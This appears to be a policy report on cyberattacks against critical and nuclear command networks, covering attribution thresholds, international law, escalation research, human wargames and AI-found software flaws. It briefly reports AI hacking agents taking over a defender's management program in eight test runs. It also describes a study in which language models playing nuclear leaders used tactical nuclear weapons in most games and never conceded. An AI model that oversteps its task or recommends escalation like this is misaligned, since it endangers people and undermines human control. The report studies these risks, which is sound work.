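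If many attackers use the same AI agent, its scans and commands will look alike, which makes it harder to tell the attackers apart but easier to recognise the tool. Once investigators recognise the tool, they can look for other traces of it, such as the model it calls and the servers that usually control it. They can then ask the hosting company who was renting one of those servers at the time. In eight runs, the agents took over the defender's own management program. That behaviour could become a way to recognise a particular model, though it would identify the software rather than the person using it.

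Asking a language model to name the culprit is much riskier. In 2025 Emanuele Mezzi and colleagues tested three leading models on 350 reports about cyberattacks and found them unreliable when the reports were of realistic length. The models were overconfident and gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Balassone and colleagues, who cite that work, add that the problem is worst where labelled examples are scarce, which is normal for attacks on command networks. Newer models may be more accurate than those tested, which are now old, but an official should want to see them tested on attacks whose perpetrators are known before trusting any percentage they give for who was responsible.

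Models also learn from published attributions, including wrong ones. A model trained on early coverage of the Polish attack, from January 2026, would have learned to attribute it to Sandworm. Asking the model five times would not correct this, because all five answers would come from the same articles.

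## What may a government do before it is sure who attacked?

Governments took 75 days to formally blame Russia for the attack on Viasat's satellite modems, and 196 days to blame it for the attack on Polish wind farms and heating plants. Much of the response to an attack cannot wait that long, but governments can do most of the urgent work without knowing who was behind it.

| Action | What officials need to know first |
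|---|---|
| Cut off an account, a device or part of a network | That it is behaving dangerously |
| Restore service or switch to manual control | That the service has failed |
| Warn the public | What the danger is and whom it affects |
| Raise the readiness of forces or repair crews | That an attack is possible |
| Sanction a person or organisation | That this person or organisation took part |
| Take countermeasures against a state | That the state is legally responsible |
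| Use force in self-defence | That an armed attack has happened or is imminent, and who is behind it |

American water utilities switched to manual control in July 2026 without waiting for the government to name a culprit. Defensive steps carry risks too. Cutting off part of a network can leave its operators unable to see what is happening on it, and an adversary may mistake higher readiness for preparations to attack. Shutting down a server abroad is also risky because the server may belong to a bystander, like the programming school whose server hackers used against Poland.

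### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a government is considering a response against one suspect. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, B the benefit of responding if it is, and C the cost of responding if it isn't. If doing nothing counts as zero, the response is worth making on average when

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong response does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for responding is 80 per cent certainty. If it does 99 times as much, the threshold is 99 per cent. A government can apologise for expelling a few diplomats by mistake, so it needs less certainty for that than for a missile strike.

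A government has to judge how likely it is that the target of its response was responsible for the attack. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that a certain group carried out an attack and, if it did, 85 per cent sure that it was working for a foreign government. The chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent. If the threshold for responding is 80 per cent, the evidence would justify sanctions on the group but not a response against the foreign government.

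The formula leaves out the suspect's reply, and the lesson that other potential attackers draw from the response. Its most serious omission is the value of waiting for evidence, because it treats the choice as now or never. Suppose a few days of investigation would settle the question for certain, and a later response would keep a fraction k of its benefit. Waiting is then worth pkB, because the government would respond only if the suspect proved guilty. Responding at once is better only if

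pB − (1 − p)C > pkB

which means

p > C / (C + (1 − k)B)

If a wrong response again does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, and delay loses a tenth of the benefit, the threshold rises from 80 to about 98 per cent. If delay would lose the whole benefit, the threshold stays at 80 per cent. Investigations seldom settle everything, so the threshold will usually be below 98 per cent. Even so, a government that is 85 per cent sure should often wait.

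A government can impose sanctions a month late with little loss, but an operation to stop an attack in progress may be useless after an hour's delay. Containing the attack makes it safer to wait for investigators because it limits the damage in the meantime. Delay can also calm a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable at which a panellist argued that slower responses to possible nuclear escalation leave room for diplomacy and restraint.

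### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

A government that always waits may invite more attacks. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled how attackers behave when they know the defender may blame the wrong party. In each round, at most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to strike. It attacks if the benefit outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender then receives a signal, which may miss an attack, falsely indicate one, or point to the wrong attacker.

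The defender gains y, a number between 0 and 1, by retaliating against a guilty party, and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. Retaliation therefore has a positive expected gain when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. This is the simple threshold again, with B = y and C = 1 − y.

The model's main finding is that attackers affect one another even if they have no contact. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others run less risk and attack more. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics attack, in which North Korea's reputation helped hide Russian hackers. In a crisis with one obvious enemy, any third party would have similar cover.

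Better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are especially hard to trace to an attacker. In an invented example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It then gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but some of them look Saudi. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran can now be too unsure to retaliate.

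| What Iran sees | After an Israeli attack, at first | After an Israeli attack, with better detection | After a Saudi attack, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Signs pointing to Israel | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Signs pointing to Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, Israel uses 80 per cent of its chances to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50 per cent. When the signs point to Israel, the odds that they are right are 16 to 5 (0.8 × 2/3 to 0.5 × 1/3), a probability of 76 per cent, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. Signs pointing to Saudi Arabia are always right.

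With better detection, signs pointing to Saudi Arabia would be right only 38 per cent of the time if attack rates stayed the same, so Iran stops acting on them. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because more Saudi attacks now look Israeli, signs pointing to Israel are right only 62 per cent of the time, and Iran stops acting on those too. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity. If each country has a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity to attack in a round, the probability of an attack rises from 43 to 67 per cent.

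In the model, detecting more attacks of every kind always helps, provided the defender identifies the attackers as well as before. Reducing false alarms also helps. Better detection could do harm if monitoring software began to catch many more intrusions by AI agents, because these agents can leave generic traces that fit several suspects.

Demanding too much certainty can also backfire. In another example, American officials discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack lacks it, they now doubt that North Korea was responsible and don't retaliate, even on evidence that would once have led them to do so. The chance that North Korea attacks therefore rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Waiting can be right after a particular attack, even though a reputation for insisting on perfect proof encourages further attacks.

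A government can reduce this problem by committing to a policy in advance. In the model, this makes every attacker less aggressive, although the best policy does not make retaliation harsher after every signal. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same researchers say more simply that a government should retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't.

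They also find that giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence. This conclusion is much less reliable in a crisis between nuclear powers, because nobody in the model can strike back after retaliation. If the defender mistakenly retaliates against an innocent country, that country's response could be the most harmful consequence.

### When a state answers for hackers

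Knowing which group attacked is not enough to hold a state legally responsible. Under the articles usually cited, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the actions of its own agencies even when their officers exceed their orders. If a centre of Russia's FSB attacked Poland, Russia is responsible whether or not anyone in the Kremlin approved.

A state is responsible for an outside group's acts if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the acts as its own. The International Court of Justice applied a demanding test in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court held that it was not responsible for their abuses because it did not have "effective control" of the operations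 in which the abuses happened.

A group called CyberAv3ngers claimed the July attacks on American water systems. If its members are officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Iran is legally responsible for what they did. If they are volunteers who received money and tools from the Guards, Iran probably isn't responsible for their actions, though it may have broken other obligations by helping them.

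### Countermeasures and force

A government may always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, and international law sets no standard of proof for these. Many sanctions are also acts of this kind. People and companies under EU sanctions can challenge them in court, so the EU needs evidence against each person or company. However, its cyber sanctions rules treat sanctioning them as separate from holding a state responsible.

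A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as disabling another state's servers, that a victim state takes to make the responsible state stop or repair the harm. It must be proportionate and must not involve force. The victim normally has to call on the responsible state to stop before taking countermeasures, except in urgent cases.

No treaty fixes how much proof a countermeasure requires. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a government that takes one against the wrong state may itself have broken the law, even if its mistake was honest. Britain and the United States say they have no legal duty to publish their evidence.

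The plea of necessity is an exception because it doesn't require another state to be responsible for the attack. A government may break an international obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if doing so doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. This might cover disabling a hijacked foreign server during an attack on a power grid, but it would not cover punishment afterwards.

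The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an "armed attack". Most governments that have published a view judge whether a cyberattack qualifies by comparing its scale and effects with those of an attack with conventional weapons. A cyberattack that opened a dam and flooded a town would qualify, while the one that cut power in Ukraine for a few hours in 2015 probably would not. An attack that disabled a missile-warning network is harder to classify, because it might cause no deaths or physical damage yet leave a country more exposed than the bombing of a base would. No government is publicly known to have treated a cyberattack alone as an armed attack against it.

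In 2015, UN members also endorsed eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. One is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its use, in breach of their legal obligations. Another is that a victim should consider all the relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. The infrastructure norm doesn't clearly cover intruders such as Volt Typhoon, who gained access but are not known to have damaged anything.

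Governments disagree about several of the rules themselves.

| Question | One position | Another position |
|---|---|---|
| Can an intrusion break the law just by violating sovereignty? | France says it can | Britain says it must break some more specific rule |
| May allies take countermeasures on a victim's behalf? | Estonia said in 2019 that they may | France said in 2019 that they may not |
| Does every unlawful use of force allow self-defence? | The United States says it does | Most others say only the gravest do |
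| Is existing law enough? | Western governments mostly say it is | Russia wants a new treaty |

The dispute over allies matters most to small countries, which may have no means of taking a cyber countermeasure themselves.

### When the failed network is private

The company that runs a failed network usually acts first, because it controls the equipment and knows how it works. American agencies can offer advice and staff but generally cannot take over the company's systems. The law bars the company from breaking into the attacker's computers to retaliate. The government has stronger powers in an emergency. For example, once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order electricity companies to take protective measures.

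Officials may not know that separate failures form one attack until companies report them.

| Rule | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a qualifying incident occurred, and 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet in force in November 2026 |
| North American grid reliability standards | One hour after determining that a reportable incident occurred | In force |
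| NIS2, an EU directive on essential services | Early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72, and a final report a month later | In force through national laws |

CIRCIA's incident-reporting rule will apply to many operators in 16 sectors, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, which went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), although the grid standards also require large electricity companies to notify it.

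Other parts of the American system are also unfinished. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes a forthcoming requirement that these contractors report breaches within 72 hours. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that associations of infrastructure operators are asking Congress to renew that law for another ten years.

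The European rule, NIS2, suits the first hours better than CIRCIA because it covers serious disruptions whatever their cause. Its early warning must include any suspicion of a malicious act. CIRCIA concerns events that happen "without lawful authority", so a company that blames its own contractors may not think it has anything to report. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant made that mistake. But even 24 hours is a long time in a military crisis, so officials also need direct contact with the operators of the most important networks.

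### Who decides on nuclear use

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records that four of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed human control. According to the resolution, China and the United States agreed in November 2024 to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and France and Britain have a policy, similar to the American one, of keeping people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The resolution mentions no such statement by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

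The French and British wording covers more than the final decision. A government that let software assess missile warnings without human review could still say that a person made the final decision, but it could hardly say that people controlled every action critical to informing that decision.

The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It is not legally binding. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Their votes don't show that they plan to automate a launch, since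 three of the six had already promised human control.

A new treaty looks unlikely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nonetheless suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear questions. Governments could start by agreeing on a minimum time for a decision. None of the pledges that a human will decide sets one, so a government that gave its president two minutes to judge a warning would still be keeping its pledge.

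## Can an attack on command networks turn a crisis into a war?

No publicly known cyberattack has started a war, but many researchers think an attack on a command network could start one, particularly between nuclear powers. Leaders who can't track or contact their forces may fear they are about to lose them. Most of this research is about how a conventional war could become nuclear, with less on how a crisis could become a war.

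### Three paths to nuclear use

Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) distinguishes between deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation and accident. A cyberattack could lead to each in a different way.

In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to use nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. Suppose a government's hackers can block a rival's launch orders for a few hours, but a routine update could shut them out at any time. The government may decide to destroy the rival's missiles while the access lasts. Or the rival may find the intruders, conclude that it will soon be unable to retaliate, and fire first. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatens nuclear war if its leadership judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

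In inadvertent escalation, both sides act deliberately but neither intends the result. For example, during a conventional war, one side's hackers might disable a communications link to slow the enemy's aircraft. If the enemy also uses that link to control nuclear weapons, it might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one and respond as if it were.

In an accident, a country's leaders never choose to use nuclear weapons. Suppose they fear hackers so much that they put their forces on alert and allow local commanders to launch if the capital has been destroyed (predelegation). A cable then fails, and a commander who can't reach the capital wrongly concludes that it has been destroyed.

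Researchers disagree about how to classify a first strike made out of fear. Schneider counts it as deliberate because the state that fires means to do so. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, counts it as inadvertent if the other side's actions were not meant to escalate the conflict. The distinction matters for prevention because a government planning a surprise attack has to be convinced that it would fail, while a frightened government has to be convinced that nobody is about to disarm it.

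### A satellite goes silent

Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, links or sensors for both nuclear and non-nuclear purposes. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives four reasons why it is becoming more dangerous: non-nuclear weapons threaten more of these shared systems, nuclear forces depend more on them, the United States has cut back on spares to save money, and the American, Russian and Chinese militaries plan to attack an enemy's command systems in a conventional war.

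American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack, but as War on the Rocks explains, they also alert defences against non-nuclear missiles. An imagined war between the United States and China illustrates Acton's argument.

1. China fires conventional missiles at an American air base. A satellite detects the launches, and interceptors destroy many of the missiles.
2. Chinese commanders want the next salvo to get through, so their hackers disrupt the satellite's ground station. They have no plans for a nuclear attack.
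3. In Washington, the satellite's data stop. The cause could be a fault, an attempt to protect conventional missiles, or an attempt to blind the United States before a nuclear strike.
4. Fearing a nuclear strike, the president disperses bombers and raises the alert level of nuclear forces.
5. Chinese leaders see this and fear for their own, smaller nuclear force. They prepare to launch as soon as their sensors report incoming missiles, so a false alarm could now start a nuclear war.

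How alarmed the Americans should be at the third step depends on whether they remember that the satellite also has a conventional role. Suppose they see a 2 per cent chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike, and a 90 per cent chance that it would disrupt the satellite first if it were. If they consider only the satellite's nuclear role, they may put the chance of losing it for any other reason at 2 per cent. Losing the satellite is then 45 times as likely if a nuclear strike is coming as if one is not, and the loss raises their estimate of a strike from 2 to 48 per cent.

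If they realise that China had a 50 per cent chance of attacking the satellite for conventional reasons, the silence is only 1.8 times more likely, and their estimate rises to about 3.5 per cent. This supports Acton's simplest remedy, which is to make officials and war planners more aware that systems have shared uses.

Even with that awareness, the Americans have still lost the satellite and must judge the next alarm with fewer sensors. Their declared policy may add to the pressure. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government warned that it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear warning and command systems. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and thinks an adversary might dismiss it as bluster.

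Three mistakes are more likely with hacking than with bombing: a government may take spying for an attack, malicious software may spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one, or a government may blame its opponent for something a third party did. Acton adds that a good cyberattack is so hard to detect that a state could rationally suspect one without any sign of it, and might blame hackers when an old component fails.

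Good evidence supports the premises of this argument. Shared satellites exist, and Chinese analysts have written about the danger of hackers entering China's nuclear command system. Russian experts publicly disagree about whether Russia's networks are too isolated to hack.

There is much less evidence that such an attack would lead to nuclear use. The closest real case is from May 2024, when Ukrainian drones struck early-warning radars in Russia. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has none, so Russian leaders had less reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow than they would have had in a war with the United States.

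### More satellites, more owners

The American military is moving more of its work onto commercial satellites. The Space Force's 2024 strategy identified 13 mission areas for them, including missile warning and command and control, according to The Washington Times (2025). *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes the head of the Space Force, General Chance Saltzman, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400.

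Spreading the work across many satellites is a good defence against missiles, because losing one would matter little. It works less well against hackers if the satellites share software, since hackers could use one flaw to disable them all. Hackers can also cut off a satellite's users without attacking the satellite itself, as they did with Viasat. A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage many satellites at once, and US Space Command has invited companies to classified exercises on that threat, planned for every quarter from March 2026 (SatNews, 2026).

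Commercial satellites may also carry conventional military messages, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them unrelated to nuclear weapons. Cleobury and Mennesson (2025), in *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, propose that states commit not to target satellites used for nuclear command. A state could hardly keep that promise if it didn't know which commercial satellites carried nuclear messages, and the state sending those messages would have good reason to keep that secret.

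### Does the shape of the network matter?

Schneider argues that research on cyberattacks and nuclear war has neglected how networks are built. If ten radars all report to one processing centre, a random failure at one of the 11 sites has only a 1 in 11 chance of hitting the centre, but an attacker will choose the centre every time. If the radars reported to several centres by different routes, the attacker would have to disable many sites at once.

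She combines this with entanglement to predict which path to nuclear use is most likely.

| | A few large hubs with few links | Many small sites with many links |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional networks are separate** | Deliberate use | Most resilient, but slowest and most expensive |
| **Nuclear and conventional networks are shared** | Inadvertent use | Accidental use |

A command hub that serves only nuclear forces encourages a deliberate first strike because the attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and how much damage will follow. A hub shared with conventional forces is worth attacking even in a conventional war, and its loss also harms nuclear forces. If the forces share many small sites instead, each is a less attractive target, but the network becomes so complicated that an attack or a fault can have unexpected effects.

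American missile warning once depended on a few satellites that did little else. Now many sensors send data to a smaller number of centres, where software merges the data, partly by machine learning. Losing one sensor matters less than it did, but the centres have become more valuable targets.

Schneider thinks the most dangerous attacks alter data to undermine people's trust in it. Operators who discover one false report may start to doubt all the others, especially if they don't understand the algorithm that combined them. If nuclear forces are already on alert for fear of hackers, even a small error could then lead to an accidental launch. Elsewhere in the article, she calls attacks on command posts and weapons the most dangerous. Both claims can be true only if attacks on command posts and weapons would do the most harm but are very difficult, while attacks on data are more likely to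 succeed.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that hubs, the best-connected sites in a network, are weak points. Schneider gives the internet as an example of a resilient network, but the example mainly shows that the internet survives random failures. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási found in 2000 that networks like it quickly break into disconnected pieces when someone removes the hubs. Having many links is therefore not enough to make a network resilient if a few sites still matter far more than the rest.

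A further claim, that a weak hub would lead a government to start a nuclear war, has indirect support from the wargames described below. Players who could disable an enemy's command network became more aggressive, but the designers did not vary the network's shape. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* describes a later series that varied the structure of early-warning networks. Her 2026 article argues from network theory and earlier studies.

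Schneider relies largely on Acton's work for her claim about entanglement, and on studies of complicated organisations for her claim about accidents. Her claim about trust has the weakest support. In the best-known nuclear false alarms, officers who doubted their screens held back, and she acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious about such alarms. An officer who no longer trusts the data may be more likely to ignore a real attack than to respond to a false alarm.

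### The case for restraint

Researchers who study cyber operations are generally less worried about escalation than those who start from nuclear theory. Schneider cites studies of large sets of incidents, wartime hacking, wargames and opinion surveys, which find that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* also concludes from decades of research that digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation.

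This has several plausible explanations. The physical effects of a cyber-attack are usually limited and temporary, and people react less emotionally to a hacked computer than to a bombed building. Access to a network is hard to gain and keep, which makes hacking a clumsy way to coerce anyone. Countries also depend on some of the same networks, so an attacker may harm itself.

Secrecy may help too, because a government attacked in secret is under less public pressure to retaliate. But it also makes such attacks more tempting. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* suggests that each side in a crisis will consider limited or reversible attacks on the other's command systems early on, partly because the public and other countries wouldn't see them.

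Other researchers doubt that the peaceful record would hold in a serious crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the same cyber capabilities can ease tensions under some political conditions and start a conflict under others. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) considers how a government might use force after finding intruders who could be either spying or preparing an attack, and concludes that this danger cannot be dismissed in a US-China crisis. The Cato Institute accepts that cyber operations have not led to escalation so far, but warned that American policies allowing pre-emptive cyberattacks could change that.

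The record is also too small to rule out a rare disaster. Suppose researchers had studied 100 serious cyberattacks and none had led to war. If each attack had carried a 3 per cent risk of war, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no wars. A 3 per cent risk would be far too high if the war could be nuclear. Most of the real attacks on record targeted companies and ordinary government networks, not nuclear command.

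Some reasons for restraint apply better than others to nuclear command. Nuclear networks are well guarded and attackers can't rehearse on them, so uncertainty should discourage attacks there at least as much as elsewhere. But temporary damage is much less reassuring when leaders have only minutes to decide, and people's calm response to a hacked bank is weak evidence of how a president would respond to losing contact with the country's submarines.

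### What 115 teams of players did

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested these ideas on 580 people in 115 teams. About 71 per cent of the participants were American, more than half had at least 15 years' professional experience, and 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

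The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Others had the weapon and learned that the neighbour had one too, and the rest faced neither condition.

| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used its cyber weapon in the severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
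|---|---|---|---|
| Had a cyber weapon | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had a cyber weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the severe one, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the four groups were about the same size, that is roughly nine teams. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance of all nine coming from the half that had it would be about 1 in 500. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is only about three teams and could easily be due to chance.

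Overconfidence seems to have been a bigger problem than fear. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its nuclear command. About 30 per cent of the teams that had no cyberweapon for this included one in their plans anyway. Players who had the weapon and were also vulnerable to such an attack tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability, although the researchers had described both in almost the same words.

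Vulnerable teams were more restrained with nuclear weapons, but some players said they held back because they thought their own weapons might not work. A leader who still controlled the weapons but expected to lose that control soon might decide differently. Some vulnerable teams also planned to automate launches or hand authority to lower commanders. One team would have let those commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command network alone, so a communications failure could lead to an accidental war.

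The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one is likely to be. The games also had no opponent to respond, so they show what teams planned to do first, not how a war would have developed.

### What three language models did

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

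In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both chose at the same time. An accident rule sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, and only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

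At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for limited military use, in 95 per cent of the games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the accident rule had raised a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

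In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won six of eight. The deadlines came with stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that kept escalating may have been playing the game well, which doesn't mean it had no objection to nuclear war. Payne used only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced the three that were tested.

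### What the games can show about leaders

The 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons can't be compared directly with the 95 per cent of games in which a model did. Each human team made one plan for the severe crisis, whereas the models' games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 choices by the two sides. If every choice had an independent 9 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 95 per cent of the games would include nuclear use. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages whether the models were as cautious as people. A fairer test gives both the same task. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did so, and reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than human experts.

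War games with human players can show which arguments persuade a group of advisers and which mistakes they tend to make. The overconfidence in cyber weapons is useful evidence of such a mistake, because both experts and students showed it. But players know that nobody will die, and they don't have a leader's responsibility or access to secret intelligence. In a real crisis, they might be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons because people would die, or less reluctant if their own country was about to be destroyed.

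Researchers can learn much less about leaders from language models, because a model has no country or family to lose and has learned partly from what strategists have written. Models are cheap to run, so researchers can simulate a crisis thousands of times to find scenarios worth testing on people. These simulations also provide direct evidence of how the models themselves behave, which matters if staff use one to draft options. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* argues that researchers should prioritize learning how AI influences real people making hard decisions. Studying that influence requires games in which people receive advice from a model.

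### Less time to decide, or more

A leader's time to decide is the missile's flight time minus the time staff need to assess the warning and send an order. If the flight takes 25 minutes, the assessment 8 and the order 5, the leader has 12 minutes to decide. If AI cut the assessment to 3 minutes, the leader would have 17. Officials could use the extra time to check another sensor or call the other government.

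AI could also make some of the misunderstandings Acton describes less likely. Software that merges data from many sensors can maintain a usable picture when one satellite stops transmitting, so losing that satellite would cause less alarm. Faster analysis of malicious software might show within minutes that an intruder had come to spy, although the intruder could still use the same access to attack until somebody closed it. But a government might be more likely to blame its rival for a third party's intrusion if the rival and the third party used the same AI hacking program.

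The extra minutes disappear if the other side speeds up too. A government that thinks its rival's AI can quickly find its mobile missile launchers may decide it has to use them sooner. Faster warning could also encourage governments to adopt a policy of launching before enemy missiles land, by making that policy seem more practical. Automating the launch, as some of the human teams proposed, would leave no time for anyone to discover a mistake.

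Knowing that a rival uses AI may matter less. In 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* games randomly varied what experienced national-security officials knew about a rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. How people behave when AI leaves them less time or advises them directly is a separate question. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines suggests that a model that seemed cautious in unhurried exercises might recommend something much more aggressive once staff told it that only ten minutes remained.

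## Can AI defend these networks?

AI can already find flaws in software, spot intruders and cut them off. But the flaws remain until people check and install the repairs, most intrusion alarms are false, and an AI defender that cuts off the wrong machine can cause the outage the attacker wanted.

### Repairs can't keep up

An AI model looks for flaws by reading a program's code and guessing where the program might mishandle an input. It then writes such an input and runs the program on it. If the program crashes or reveals data it shouldn't, the model has found a candidate flaw. People then confirm the flaw is real, the program's maintainers write and release a patch that corrects it, and everyone who uses the program has to test and install the patch. AI has sped up the search far more than the steps after it.

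Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software, the freely shared code inside many commercial products.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

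About 94 per cent of the reviewed candidate flaws were real, so false reports are not the main difficulty. The outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. The patching figure may be low because some patches may not have been counted and some reports were recent.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says several maintainers were short of time and some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Many of them are volunteers. Companies that repair their own code are much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, and business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

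A patch doesn't protect a network until operators install it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Suppose a utility's engineers can test and install 20 patches a month. They keep up if 15 relevant patches arrive each month, but if that number doubles to 30, they fall behind by 10 a month and have 120 known flaws still unpatched after a year. Finding flaws faster would only add to the backlog. Skipping the tests would reduce it, but a bad patch can itself cause an outage, and bad patches are one suspected cause of some of the November 2026 outages.

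Attackers also learn from patches, because the announcement and the changed code show where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these clues into working attacks. Defenders therefore have less time to test a growing number of patches.

Industrial control systems are the hardest to patch. An office laptop needs only a restart, but for a turbine's controller, engineers may have to check that the new software still reacts in time and works with the equipment around it, then stop the turbine to install it. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a patch released on a random day waits six months on average. Some controllers are so old that nobody writes patches for them.

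Other flaws are hidden inside components. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but a device with the old version built in stays vulnerable until its manufacturer issues new software and its owner installs it.

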